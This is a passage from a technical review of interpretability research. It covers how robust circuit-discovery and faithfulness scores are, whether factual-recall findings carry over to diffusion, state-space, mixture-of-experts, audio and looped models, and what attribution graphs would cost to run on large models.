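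So the animacy study doesn't contradict the work on variants. It found high overlap across new samples of one kind of prompt, and a mixture of mechanisms can be just as stable under resampling. Suppose an edge has an effect of 4 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half. Its average over a sample of 500 prompts will almost always be between 1.8 and 2.2, so the edge gets about the same score each time, although its effect isn't 2 on any prompt. A larger sample makes the average more precise but doesn't reveal the two groups.

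Rai and colleagues therefore suggest grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. Their method works as follows:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 percent of the total score.
3. Compress these marks to 20 numbers per prompt and use a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numbers.
4. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

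This method cleanly separated prompts from different tasks without using the task labels. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. The groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of these pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the remaining pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

The automatic rule for choosing the number of groups created too many within a single task, so Rai and colleagues set the number to match the variants they had written. Someone studying an unfamiliar task wouldn't know that number. The groups also depend on the accuracy of EAP-IG's scores for individual prompts, which are noisier than averages across prompts. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses, and somebody still has to work out what the prompts in each group have in common.

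### Other ways of ablating and scoring

The 2022 IOI circuit's score of 87 percent depends heavily on the ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with different ablations. The original test replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages, except at the token positions where the circuit used them. Ablating individual edges instead raised the score, and the median was well above 100 percent when they kept the circuit's edges only at the token positions where the circuit used them. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages generally lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

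The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent.

Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, because different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues illustrated this with a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a known program. The model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt of a given length. Swapping in the edge's value from another prompt therefore changes nothing, which suggests the edge isn't part of the circuit, but setting it to zero removes information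 the model needs, which suggests it is. Similarly, zero ablation on IOI can reveal the parts that make the model output a name at all, while replacing activations with averages from similar prompts reveals only the parts that determine which of the names it outputs.

When circuits differ because of the scoring method, it is harder to argue that the methods are answering different questions. Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the EAP family in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B. On the greater-than task, one version gave a circuit of 10 edges and another gave one of 28. These circuits disagreed with the full model on 20 and 19 percent of prompts, respectively, but shared only about three edges. The IOI results are less informative. Overlap was as low as 0.07, but every IOI circuit in the comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69 percent of prompts, and there is no reason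 to expect failed circuits to match each other.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that divides responsibility for the answer among earlier components. The comparison covered six tasks and five models, using circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

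### Other circuits that work as well

More data and better scores could reduce the noise in a circuit, but they wouldn't help if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained the network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

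They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. These had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates, partly because the same activations can support different labels. If a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are, a cut-off of 0.25 makes it an OR gate and a cut-off of 0.75 makes it an AND gate. XOR can also be computed through different intermediate steps, either as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a".

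Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit also produced incompatible explanations. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network that passed every swap test, including matches for both algorithms. These explanations address the same question under the same rules but differ on which steps the network performs or where it performs them.

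When the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, at least up to four gates. So it's unclear how many to expect in a language model, which is vastly larger but also does many more tasks with the same weights.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for different circuits that do the same task. They trained an on-off switch for each edge so that the edges left on would do the task with all the others set to zero. In later runs they added a penalty for reusing edges. On IOI, this gave two subgraphs of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 0.04. On eight other tasks, pairs of subgraphs with accuracies above 91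 percent overlapped by 0.05 to 0.11.

Chen and colleagues argue that this differs from self-repair, because the rival subgraphs are already active in the normal model. But their results give reason to doubt how independent the subgraphs are. Removing the first subgraph from the full model reduced accuracy to 46 percent, about chance. The second subgraph had lost only the 96 shared edges, so an independent mechanism should have kept working. Either some shared edges are essential, or zeroing over a thousand edges disrupts the model in other ways.

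There is also some evidence of a common core. Across 20 runs on IOI, the same 11 edges appeared in every subgraph, and those edges alone gave over 90 percent accuracy. When Chen and colleagues banned the three most important of them, the search found no subgraph with above 80 percent accuracy. But when they separated the prompts by the order of the names, it found good subgraphs for each order without those three edges. Franco and colleagues had also found different circuits for the two orders, so the apparent core may partly result from treating two mechanisms as one.

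Many of the competing circuits probably exist because the test was easy to pass. A subgraph only had to score the right name above the wrong one, whatever else it predicted. When Chen and colleagues used a different search method and required circuits to match the full model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap between IOI circuits from different runs rose from 0.06 to 0.34.

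In the animacy study, removing the 20 highest-ranked edges from the full model reduced faithfulness to below 0.1, and a new search that excluded the original circuit found no strong replacement. One could still exist, because Punzo and colleagues only reran EAP-IG and did not train a subgraph to avoid the old edges.

### From a high score to "the mechanism"

If a circuit for mother tongues has a faithfulness of 0.9, a researcher needs several further premises to conclude that the circuit is how the model gets from "Merkel" to "German".

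The score can be calculated for each prompt as well as averaged across prompts. For the 2022 IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that the scores for the middle half of the prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points. A few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal probability, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

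The prompts must also share a mechanism. This seems to be true of repeated sequences, where circuits transferred in both directions between every pair of variants, but it is doubtful for IOI and for objects in boxes.

If the circuit explains this task in particular, removing it should harm the task more than removing another task's circuit would. Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit, made of heads and MLP layers, lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more, on average, than removing a different task's circuit. These circuits were consistent from prompt to prompt largely because they contained the same general-purpose MLP layers. The most important parts of the animacy circuits were also mostly MLP layers, especially the first, so some of their stability may have the same cause. A comparison with random edges can't rule this out. Circuits made of single neurons were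 specific to their tasks but varied greatly between prompts.

Another premise is that a circuit works the same way by itself as it does inside the full model. The smallest subgraph that Chen and colleagues found for IOI casts doubt on this. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This subgraph chose the right name on 86.7 percent of prompts. In the full model, head 10.7 usually suppresses "Mary", the right answer. In the subgraph, the head's queries and keys receive no input, so it should attend equally to every token. It would then suppress "John" more than "Mary" because "John" appears twice. If this explanation is right, the subgraph gets the answer through a mechanism that the full model doesn't rely on.

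The last premise is that no rival circuit or interpretation fits equally well. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that an explanation can be useful without being unique, as long as it predicts what interventions will do. But a researcher who wants to erase a fact needs to know about every route that could restore it.

High faithfulness therefore supports a narrower claim, that these edges are enough to reproduce the average behaviour on these prompts under this ablation. To claim more, a researcher should:

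- State the prompts, counterfactuals, ablation, scoring method and cut-off.
- Repeat the search on resampled prompts. The variance analysis by Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggests at least 100 resamples and an average overlap above 0.8.
- Test the circuit on variants of the task, in both directions, and check whether groups of prompts need separate circuits.
- Repeat the search with another scoring method, and the test with another ablation.
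- Report the spread of scores across prompts, including those the model gets wrong.
- Compare the circuit with random edges and with circuits for other tasks.
- Remove the circuit from the full model, then actively search for a rival with different edges.
- Use the proposed explanation to predict a specific new answer, as in the swap from Texas to California, and test the prediction in the full model.

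Punzo and colleagues ran several of these checks and concluded that they had found "a powerful and robust circuit" for animacy, but not the only one.

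## Do the findings hold in other model families and architectures?

A circuit that passes all of these checks in one model may not exist in others. Suppose two models complete the sentence about John and Mary by discarding the repeated name, but one does it with a single head in layer 8 and the other with five heads spread over layers 10 to 13. The models use the same algorithm but implement it with different components.

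### Heads that change jobs during training

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared circuits across training and model size in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers saved 154 copies of each model during training. The researchers used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit in each copy that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance. The tasks were IOI, the greater-than task, subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

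Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens, then abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The same model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", stopped doing this late in training, just as a head in layer 11 started. The model's performance stayed about the same.

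To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues scored each step of the IOI circuit with path patching:

Step score = (effect of ablating the expected heads) / (effect of ablating everything earlier that could influence the same step)

For example, if ablating the S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference by 1.5 through their effect on the name movers, and ablating every earlier head lowers it by 2 in the same way, the score is 75 percent. Scores were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the final step, and did not shift dramatically when heads swapped roles. They were also high in the larger models. The researchers chose the heads separately for each copy, keeping only those that already behaved in the expected way. The scores therefore show that the known algorithm explains much of the behaviour throughout training, but other mechanisms could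 explain the rest.

The circuits differed in some details. Of the models that learned the task, all but the smallest used duplicate token heads. Copy suppression heads lower the right name's logit in GPT-2 small, but in the Pythia models they helped by lowering the wrong name's logit. The number of nodes in a circuit also correlated with model size, at 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

Tigges and colleagues found that new components appeared on a similar schedule in Pythia models of every size they studied. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion training tokens and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. Trott found that previous-token heads also emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. But all Pythia models have much the same design and training data, so Tigges and colleagues could not tell which of their findings were particular to Pythia. They also expected that harder tasks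 might give less consistent results because they allow more possible algorithms.

### From one family to another

Researchers can easily run the same search on other model families. *CircuitKIT* (2026) applied EAP-IG to two tasks in each of six families and needed to change only the model's name in the code. All 12 circuits recovered at least 91 percent of the behaviour in a patching test, and repeated searches with different seeds overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92. When the toolkit instead set everything outside the circuit to zero, scores ranged from 0.24 for IOI in Gemma 2 2B to 1.00 for IOI in Phi-2, so the patching test alone would make the method seem equally successful everywhere. Punzo and colleagues also found faithful animacy circuits in all four of their models, even when every model used the same prompts.

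These scores compare each circuit with its own model, so they don't show whether the circuits resemble one another. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared models of computer code more directly. SAE features in one model have no ready-made counterparts in another, so it used a fixed list of code concepts to compare them. Components for code structure were in early layers in DeepSeek and late layers in Qwen. In each model, the same programming languages shared the most circuitry, but the amount they shared differed between models.

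Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, asked whether the types of head in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit play the same roles in other models. Xu selected heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured how often the right name was still the top prediction. The table shows the change in that rate, in percentage points, for two models of about a billion parameters.

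| Heads removed | Pythia 1B (90.4% before) | OLMo 1B (87.8% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 |

Removing random heads from the same layers as OLMo's name movers caused an average drop of about 10 points, so even the 17-point drop is only weak evidence that the name movers matter more than other heads in those layers.

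The result for Pythia's name movers seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers carry out the last step in Pythia models of this size. Self-repair could explain the difference, since other heads may have compensated when Xu removed only the name movers. Removing the name movers and S-inhibition heads together had a much larger effect than removing either group alone. Accuracy fell to 37.6 percent, and the model began to favour the wrong name. The large effect of the previous-token heads is also ambiguous, because many computations could depend on them.

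A head's attention pattern can be a poor guide to its function. On the study's prompts, such as "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in", removing the five Pythia heads that attended most to the right city raised accuracy from 49 to 86 percent. Most of these heads attended mainly to the first token, and their weaker attention to the city did not help.

The study reports that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on only 57 percent of IOI prompts, barely above chance, while *Interpretability in the Wild* reported 99.3 percent. A gap that large probably comes from a difference in the prompts or the test, and someone should find the cause before relying on the study's comparisons between models.

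### Does attention recall facts in Qwen?

The evidence about facts covers more models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* ran causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 facts for each. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers at the subject's last token had the largest effect, consistent with the usual account. In the Qwen models, restoring early attention layers also had a notable effect, which in the 1.5-billion-parameter version was concentrated around a single layer.

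The DeepSeek models in the study are versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek trained further to imitate its R1 model. Each kept the pattern of the model it started from, so whatever causes the difference seems to persist through much extra training.

A second test produced a different result. The researchers restored the stream at the subject but kept the outputs of the most influential attention or MLP layers at their corrupted values, much as Meng and colleagues had done in GPT-2 XL. The table shows how much of the restoration effect this removed.

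| Model | Holding attention layers | Holding MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, the MLP layers matter most in every model, and attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. The researchers argue that the test underestimates the importance of attention, because information can reach the same place by another route when one attention layer is blocked. So they ran a third test, setting the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject and counting related words, much as Geva and colleagues had done. Blocking early attention substantially reduced this count in most Qwen models.

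The third test is inconclusive because it doesn't measure correct answers, and because it found the same dependence on early attention in Llama 3.2 3B, where tracing had found none. One of the Qwen-based DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. GPT-2 Large also departed from the GPT family's pattern in the tracing test.

Restoring an early attention layer's output could have a clear effect even if the attention weights don't contain the facts. The layer might only gather the tokens of the subject's name, in which case restoring its output would undo the noise without adding anything about the person. The researchers tested this with single-token subjects, which have no pieces to gather, and found the same contrast between the families. But a head can also attend to its own position and pass on the token there, so restoring its output may still bring back the name rather than the fact.

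Nobody has identified what makes Qwen different. The researchers compared the models' MLP width, number of heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, and none of these matched the pattern. Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, for example, use the same type of attention.

Early attention seems to play a larger role in recall in Qwen, but alongside the MLP layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* traced facts in Qwen2.5 7B and found that the main contribution came from MLP layers, with a secondary one from early attention. The entity cells in Qwen2.5's early MLP layers also suggest that those layers still matter.

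### Models that fill in masked words

All the models discussed so far generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage. To answer a question, it starts with a row of masks where the answer should be and fills them in over several steps. Its attention runs in both directions, so in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the vector at "Merkel" can include information from the later words "mother tongue", unlike in a left-to-right model.

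The 2026 editing study compared two diffusion models with left-to-right models of the same size and depth: LLaDA 8B with Llama 3 8B, and Dream 7B with Qwen2.5 7B. Dream's training started from Qwen2.5's weights. The researchers used ordinary causal tracing, but in the diffusion models they put eight masks after the prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first mask.

Llama, Qwen and the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream all had an important early site at the subject's last token, mostly in the MLP layers, and a late one at the answer position, mostly in attention. Two other methods, one based on gradients and one on setting MLP outputs to zero, found the same early site. The early peak was weaker in the diffusion models. Tracing usually gives sharper results on facts that a model is confident about, so the researchers compared facts with similar starting probabilities. Even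 then, LLaDA's peak was only 18 to 57 percent as high as Llama's, and Dream's was 41 to 72 percent as high as Qwen's. The researchers conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions.

In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) corrupted the subject with masks, which were used throughout LLaDA 8B's training, instead of with noise. They then restored different parts of the model at the subject's tokens.

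| Part restored | Share of the lost probability recovered |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 attention | 0.238 |
| Layer 0 MLP | −0.015 |
| MLP layers 1–8 | 0.781 |
| Layer 0 attention and MLP layers 1–8 | 0.943 |
| All of layers 0–8 | 0.936 |

No single MLP layer recovered more than about 0.03, so the 0.781 is the combined effect of multiple layers. Guo and colleagues propose that layer 0 attention copies the wording of the relation into the subject's position, and that the next eight MLP layers use the combined subject and relation to look up the fact.

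The five numbers alone don't establish this order of events. The two separate effects add up to 1.019, slightly more than the joint effect of 0.943, so there is no sign that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the parts. This isn't evidence against the proposal, though, because the restored MLP outputs come from a clean run in which layer 0 attention was working, so they already include any effect it had, as in the Nobel Prize example.

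Better evidence comes from limiting which words the subject's tokens could attend to in layer 0. When they could attend only to the words for the relation, 84 percent of the layer's effect remained. When they could attend only to one another, 21 percent remained. These figures are uncertain, with standard errors of 15 to 20 percentage points. It is slightly odd that attending to words like "mother tongue" helps recover an answer about Merkel in particular, so part of the effect may come from making any language more likely as an answer.

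In a separate test, Guo and colleagues used the vectors at a name to search a collection of facts, with four facts about each person or thing. When they removed what layer 0 attention had brought from the relation's words, the search still found the right person or thing every time, but chose among the four facts no better than chance. When they substituted the words of a different relation, the search shifted towards that relation. This is good evidence that the vector at the name contains the relation, although the test used a search rather than having the model answer a question.

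When Guo and colleagues restored windows of layers, they also found a peak at the subject in layers 18 to 25, but these late layers look less like a second store. They restored each peak while holding the other at its corrupted value. Restoring the late layers worked just as well with the early ones held corrupted, but restoring the early layers recovered almost nothing (0.019) with the late ones held corrupted. Information therefore has to pass through the late layers to reach the answer, but those layers don't have to add the fact themselves.

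The two studies agree about the early MLP site and a late shift to the answer position. Their numbers aren't comparable, because the editing study restored a single token after adding noise, while Guo and colleagues restored every token of the subject after masking it. The editing study found an early contribution from attention only in Qwen and Dream, but Guo and colleagues found one in LLaDA too. The editing study's use of ten-layer windows at one token may have obscured this effect, which comes mostly from layer 0.

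Guo and colleagues saw similar patterns in Dream and took this as confirmation from an independently trained model. But Dream was initialised from Qwen2.5, which also has unusual early attention. Dream may have inherited the patterns rather than developed them through diffusion training, so LLaDA is stronger evidence that diffusion models work this way.

Although the location was shared, edits worked less well in LLaDA than in Llama, especially for longer answers. The editing study used MEMIT to insert answers of different lengths. As the answer grew from one token to four, the success rate fell from 98 to 89 percent in Llama and from 92 to 27 percent in LLaDA. To insert "Inter Miami" as a footballer's team, MEMIT tuned the edit with both words masked. But when LLaDA generates the answer, it fills in one word and then predicts the other with the first already visible, and the edit had not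 been tuned for that case. Including partly filled answers in the tuning raised LLaDA's four-token success rate to 73 percent.

The problem of edits working in only one direction also persists in diffusion models. Guo and colleagues changed facts in LLaDA, then asked it for the subject given the new object. An ordinary edit left the success rate at about 22 percent, the same as with no edit. Adding a second edit at the object raised it to 42 percent, and tuning both edits on versions of the sentence with parts of the relation masked raised it to 63 percent.

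### Recurrent models without attention

A state-space model such as Mamba has no attention heads. Each layer carries a running state from token to token and updates it as it reads:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the layer's input at token t, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. In Mamba, the matrices A_t, B_t and C_t depend on the current input, so the layer can keep or discard information depending on the token.

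Most of the tools need little change to work on Mamba. Its layers still add their outputs to a residual stream, so researchers can train probes, apply the logit lens and patch the stream at any layer and token. They can also draw edges between layers and score them with gradients. The question of whether facts are in attention or MLP layers is harder to apply, because the original Mamba uses a single kind of block both to mix information between tokens and to process each token.

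The missing piece is an attention score to cut. Unrolling the equations gives a substitute:

y_t = Σ_{s≤t} M_ts x_s, where M_ts = C_t A_t A_{t−1} ··· A_{s+1} B_s

M_ts measures how much token s contributes to the output at token t, much as an attention score does. Suppose every A is 0.5, every B and C is 1, and the inputs at three tokens are 4, 2 and 1. The state is 4 after the first and second tokens and 3 after the third. The first token contributes 0.25 × 4 = 1 to the final output, so cutting its connection to the third token would lower that output from 3 to 2.

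In a transformer, a researcher can block attention from the final "is" to "Merkel" without changing any other connection. In Mamba, all the words after "Merkel", including "is", draw on the same state, so deleting Merkel's contribution from the state affects all of them. To cut only the connection to "is", the researcher has to expand the state at "is" into a sum of contributions from individual tokens and subtract Merkel's. Mamba blocks also contain a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it, and the researcher has to block this route separately.

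Factual recall in Mamba, which has no attention, looks similar to factual recall in transformers. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau reported in 2024 that causal tracing in Mamba pointed to middle layers at the subject's last token and later layers at the end of the prompt, and that rank-one edits like ROME's could insert new facts. This makes it less likely that the two sites depend on attention. They may arise in any model that reads from left to right, because the model can't identify the subject until the end of the name and has to answer at the end of the prompt. The sites in Mamba are therefore better evidence about when a model recalls a fact than about which kind of component stores it.

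### Models that choose their own components

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. A small router scores the experts and selects the best k:

y = Σ_{e in top k} g_e(x) E_e(x)

E_e(x) is the output of expert e, and g_e(x) is the weight the router gives it. OLMoE has about 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion at a time. In each layer, its router picks 8 of 64 experts, which allows more than 4 billion combinations, so two prompts about mother tongues may use different parameters.

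This creates problems for circuit scores, which average over prompts. Suppose an expert adds 4 to the right answer's logit on a tenth of the prompts and doesn't run on the others. Its average effect is 0.4, so it ranks below a component that adds 0.5 every time, even though the model may fail without it on the prompts where it runs. It would help to group the prompts by the experts they use and then average within each group, much as Rai and colleagues suggested grouping them by edge scores.

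Gradients have a further problem because the router switches abruptly between experts. Suppose experts A and B have router scores of 0.51 and 0.49, and only the top one runs. A patch that lowers A's score by 0.03 replaces A's whole output with B's. Attribution patching can't predict the result, because B wasn't running on the original prompt and so the gradient there contains no information about it. EAP-IG takes gradients on both sides of the switch, but these still leave out the sudden change in output at the switch itself.

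Routing also complicates the faithfulness test, because ablating everything outside a circuit changes the router's input and may lead it to select experts that the full model never used on that prompt. A low score could then mean that the circuit lacks an important expert, or only that it lacks the edges that guide the router. Researchers can save the router's original selections and hold them fixed, as attribution graphs do with attention scores, but the circuit would then no longer explain why the router selected those experts. Reporting faithfulness both with and without fixed selections would show how much the score depends on routing.

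Xu's study included OLMoE, but removed only attention heads, not experts. The table again shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, comparing the heads that looked specific to each task with previous-token heads.

| Task | Removing task-specific heads | Removing previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the other name (IOI) | −18 | +26 |
| Greater-than | −4.6 | −6.0 |
| Next item in a series | −1.7 | −57.6 |
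| Matching a person to a city | −9.2 | −37.6 |

Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models use previous-token heads as the basis for such tasks. The last two rows fit this idea, but the greater-than result depends on a difference of 1.4 points, and the order reverses under the logit-difference measure. The ordinary OLMo model also relied most on previous-token heads when matching people to cities. The comparison includes only one mixture-of-experts model, so there is little reason to attribute the pattern to the experts.

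Measuring only accuracy would also have missed one of the effects in OLMoE. Removing its S-inhibition heads on IOI hardly changed how often the model ranked the right name first, but cut that name's average lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95 logits.

### Facts reached through speech

In an audio-language model, an audio encoder turns sound into vectors, and an ordinary language model processes them. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced facts in Qwen2-Audio-7B using synthesised spoken prompts such as "Metropolitan France's capital". Sound has no tokens to corrupt, so they used speech recognition software to find when the subject was spoken and added noise to that stretch. They then restored windows of nine layers.

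The largest effects in the encoder came from its later layers, around 25 to 31, at the first word of the subject. In the language model, the middle MLP layers had the largest effect, as in many text-only models, and attention had smaller, more spread-out effects. Chung and colleagues conclude that the encoder and the language model jointly encode factual knowledge.

Their edits seem to support this. They scored each edit by averaging its success on the original prompt, its success on rewordings and its preservation of related facts. Editing one encoder layer scored 71.4, one language model layer 64.1, and both 77.6, compared with 29.1 for the unedited model.

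But an encoder can affect an answer without storing it. The later encoder layers presumably help identify the spoken words, so restoring them would let the language model recognise "France" and recall the capital itself. An encoder edit could work by making the encoder represent "France" as something else. Typed text doesn't pass through the encoder, so such an edit can't change the answer to the same question when it is typed. The language model would still hold the old fact, just as a ROME edit can override a fact without removing it.

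It would help to ask each question in both speech and writing after every edit. If an edit to the language model changed both answers, that would be evidence for a shared store of facts. If it changed only the answer to the spoken question, the model might have separate routes for speech and text.

### When a layer runs more than once

A looped model passes its activations through the same layers several times. With four layers and eight passes, it performs 32 steps of computation with the weights of only four layers. Patching still works, because the activations differ on each pass. A researcher can restore the stream at "kel" after step 17 and find that "German" becomes likely again. But step 17 is the first layer on its fifth pass, so the model also uses the weights that produced the effect at steps 1, 5, 9, 13, 21, 25 and 29.

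Locating an activation therefore requires specifying the pass, which is unnecessary for a weight. The same MLP layer might help to identify Merkel on the first pass and supply her mother tongue on the fifth. The question of whether this layer stores facts or processes the input would then have no single answer, even for one prompt.

Editing also becomes less precise. A layer edited with ROME processes each token once in an ordinary model, but in the looped model it processes "kel" eight times, with a different key on each pass. Any key that overlaps with the edited one triggers part of the edit. Effects can also cancel across passes. If a weight raises the answer's logit by 2 on the second pass and lowers it by 2 on the sixth, its total effect is about zero even though it affects the logit on both passes. Researchers can avoid this by unrolling the model and treating each pass as a separate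 set of nodes, but changing the weights behind one node still changes the corresponding node in every other pass.

### When the designers provide the storage

Other designs give the model a separate memory. DeepSeek's Engram (2026) adds a large table of learned vectors, which the model looks up using short sequences of recent tokens. In such a model, the tokens of "Angela Merkel" would select particular rows of the table, and the model would add some of their content to the residual stream.

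This makes one part of the search trivial, because anyone can calculate which rows a prompt uses, but the calculation doesn't show what those rows contain. A row for "Angela Merkel" might supply "German", or it might only identify the politician so that later MLP layers can supply the rest, as the entity cells seem to do. Training determines where facts are stored, and it could put common facts in the table and rare ones in the MLP layers, or store some facts in both.

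The usual causal tests can show where the answer comes from. A researcher could replace Merkel's rows with Macron's. If the answer changed from "German" to "French", the rows would matter, but they might supply either the language or just the identity. The researcher could then keep Merkel's rows and give the later MLP layers activations from the Macron prompt. If the answer stayed "German", the language probably came from the rows or the attention heads that read them.

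Deleting the rows might not remove the fact, either. A prompt that describes Merkel without naming her uses different rows, and the model may produce "German" from its ordinary weights. A built-in memory gives researchers a good first place to look, but they still have to test whether it holds the fact and whether the fact is also stored elsewhere.

| Architecture | Does the method run? | Does the finding hold? | Strength of the evidence |
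|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers of other sizes and at other stages of training | Yes | The IOI algorithm largely holds, but the heads change | Moderate; one family and simple tasks |
| Transformers from other families | Yes, with little change | Early MLP layers usually matter for facts, with more early attention in Qwen; the roles of heads vary | Moderate for facts, weak for circuits |
| Masked diffusion models | Yes, with masks at the answer | The early MLP site holds but is more diffuse, and the relation may reach the subject sooner | Moderate; two studies of overlapping models |
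| State-space models | Mostly; attention edges need a substitute | Facts appear at similar token positions and depths | Limited; mainly one study of facts |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Yes for attention heads; circuit scores need a rule for routing | Head roles differ from those in GPT-2 small; the role of experts in recall is uncertain | Weak; one model, with no experts removed |
| Audio-language models | Yes, after matching words to sound | Middle MLP layers matter; whether the encoder stores facts is unclear | Weak; one model and synthetic speech |
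| Looped models | In principle, with each pass as a separate set of nodes | Uncertain; one set of weights may have several roles | Reasoning from the design, not an experiment |
| Models with a separate lookup memory | In principle, including swaps of table rows | Uncertain; the rows are known but their role is not | Reasoning from the design, not an experiment |

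## Can the methods be applied to the largest models?

Most findings so far come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters that answered in a word or two. The largest commercial models are probably much bigger, and they often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Whether circuit analysis is practical for them depends partly on how much computation and researchers' time it takes. To use attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt, researchers have to train the transcoders, then compute and interpret a graph for each prompt.

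### Training, computing and reading

The cost of training depends heavily on the design. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each layer's features need a separate decoder matrix for their own layer and every later one, so the number of decoders for a model with L layers is

L + (L − 1) + ... + 1 = L(L + 1)/2

For a model with L layers, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs L(L+1)/2 decoders, while separate transcoders need only L. That is 465 decoders compared with 30 for a 30-layer model, and 3,240 compared with 80 for an 80-layer model. If the 30-layer model has a residual stream of 8,000 numbers and we want a million features per layer, the CLT's decoders would contain about 3.7 trillion numbers, and the separate transcoders' decoders would contain 240 billion. The layers of an ordinary transformer of that shape have only about 23 billion weights.

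The larger design does have benefits. In a comparison on GPT-2 by Lindsey and colleagues, the CLT generally performed better than separate transcoders of roughly equal total size, even though it had only about 33,000 features per layer and they had about 131,000. The group also tried to get this advantage with fewer resources by adding a direct linear connection to each separate transcoder. This improved the reconstructions but mostly did not improve the graphs of GPT-2.

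Building a graph takes much less compute than training a CLT, at least for a short prompt. With attention frozen, one backward pass from a feature gives all its incoming edges, so the number of passes grows with the number of active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku's CLT had an average of 235 active features per token, or 4,700 active features for a 20-token prompt. A 10,000-token text would have 2.35 million active features and almost 3 trillion possible pairs of them.

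Interpretation takes the most human labour. An experienced person needs about two hours to analyse one prompt, according to an estimate from Neuronpedia's podcast. They have to check what the important features respond to, group similar ones and revise the groups.

Software can do part of this. An automated pipeline for Gemma 2 2B measures how a graph's features respond to short test prompts, such as one about a city in Texas, then uses the responses to label and group the features. One feature in the Dallas graph had the existing automatic label "AssemblyCulture". The pipeline labelled it as related to Texas, which fits the Texas government document that activated it most strongly.

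The evidence for the pipeline is still thin. On five prompts, its grouped features had an average replacement score of 0.54, compared with 0.70 for the graphs they came from. The score measures how much influence passes through the chosen features, so it would be about the same if their labels were wrong. When the prompt named a different person or place, about 64 percent of the features carried over, far more often in early layers than in late ones. The pipeline also failed on a French prompt until its developer added French test prompts, and at that point nobody had checked the labels with interventions.

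### Thousands of tokens before the answer

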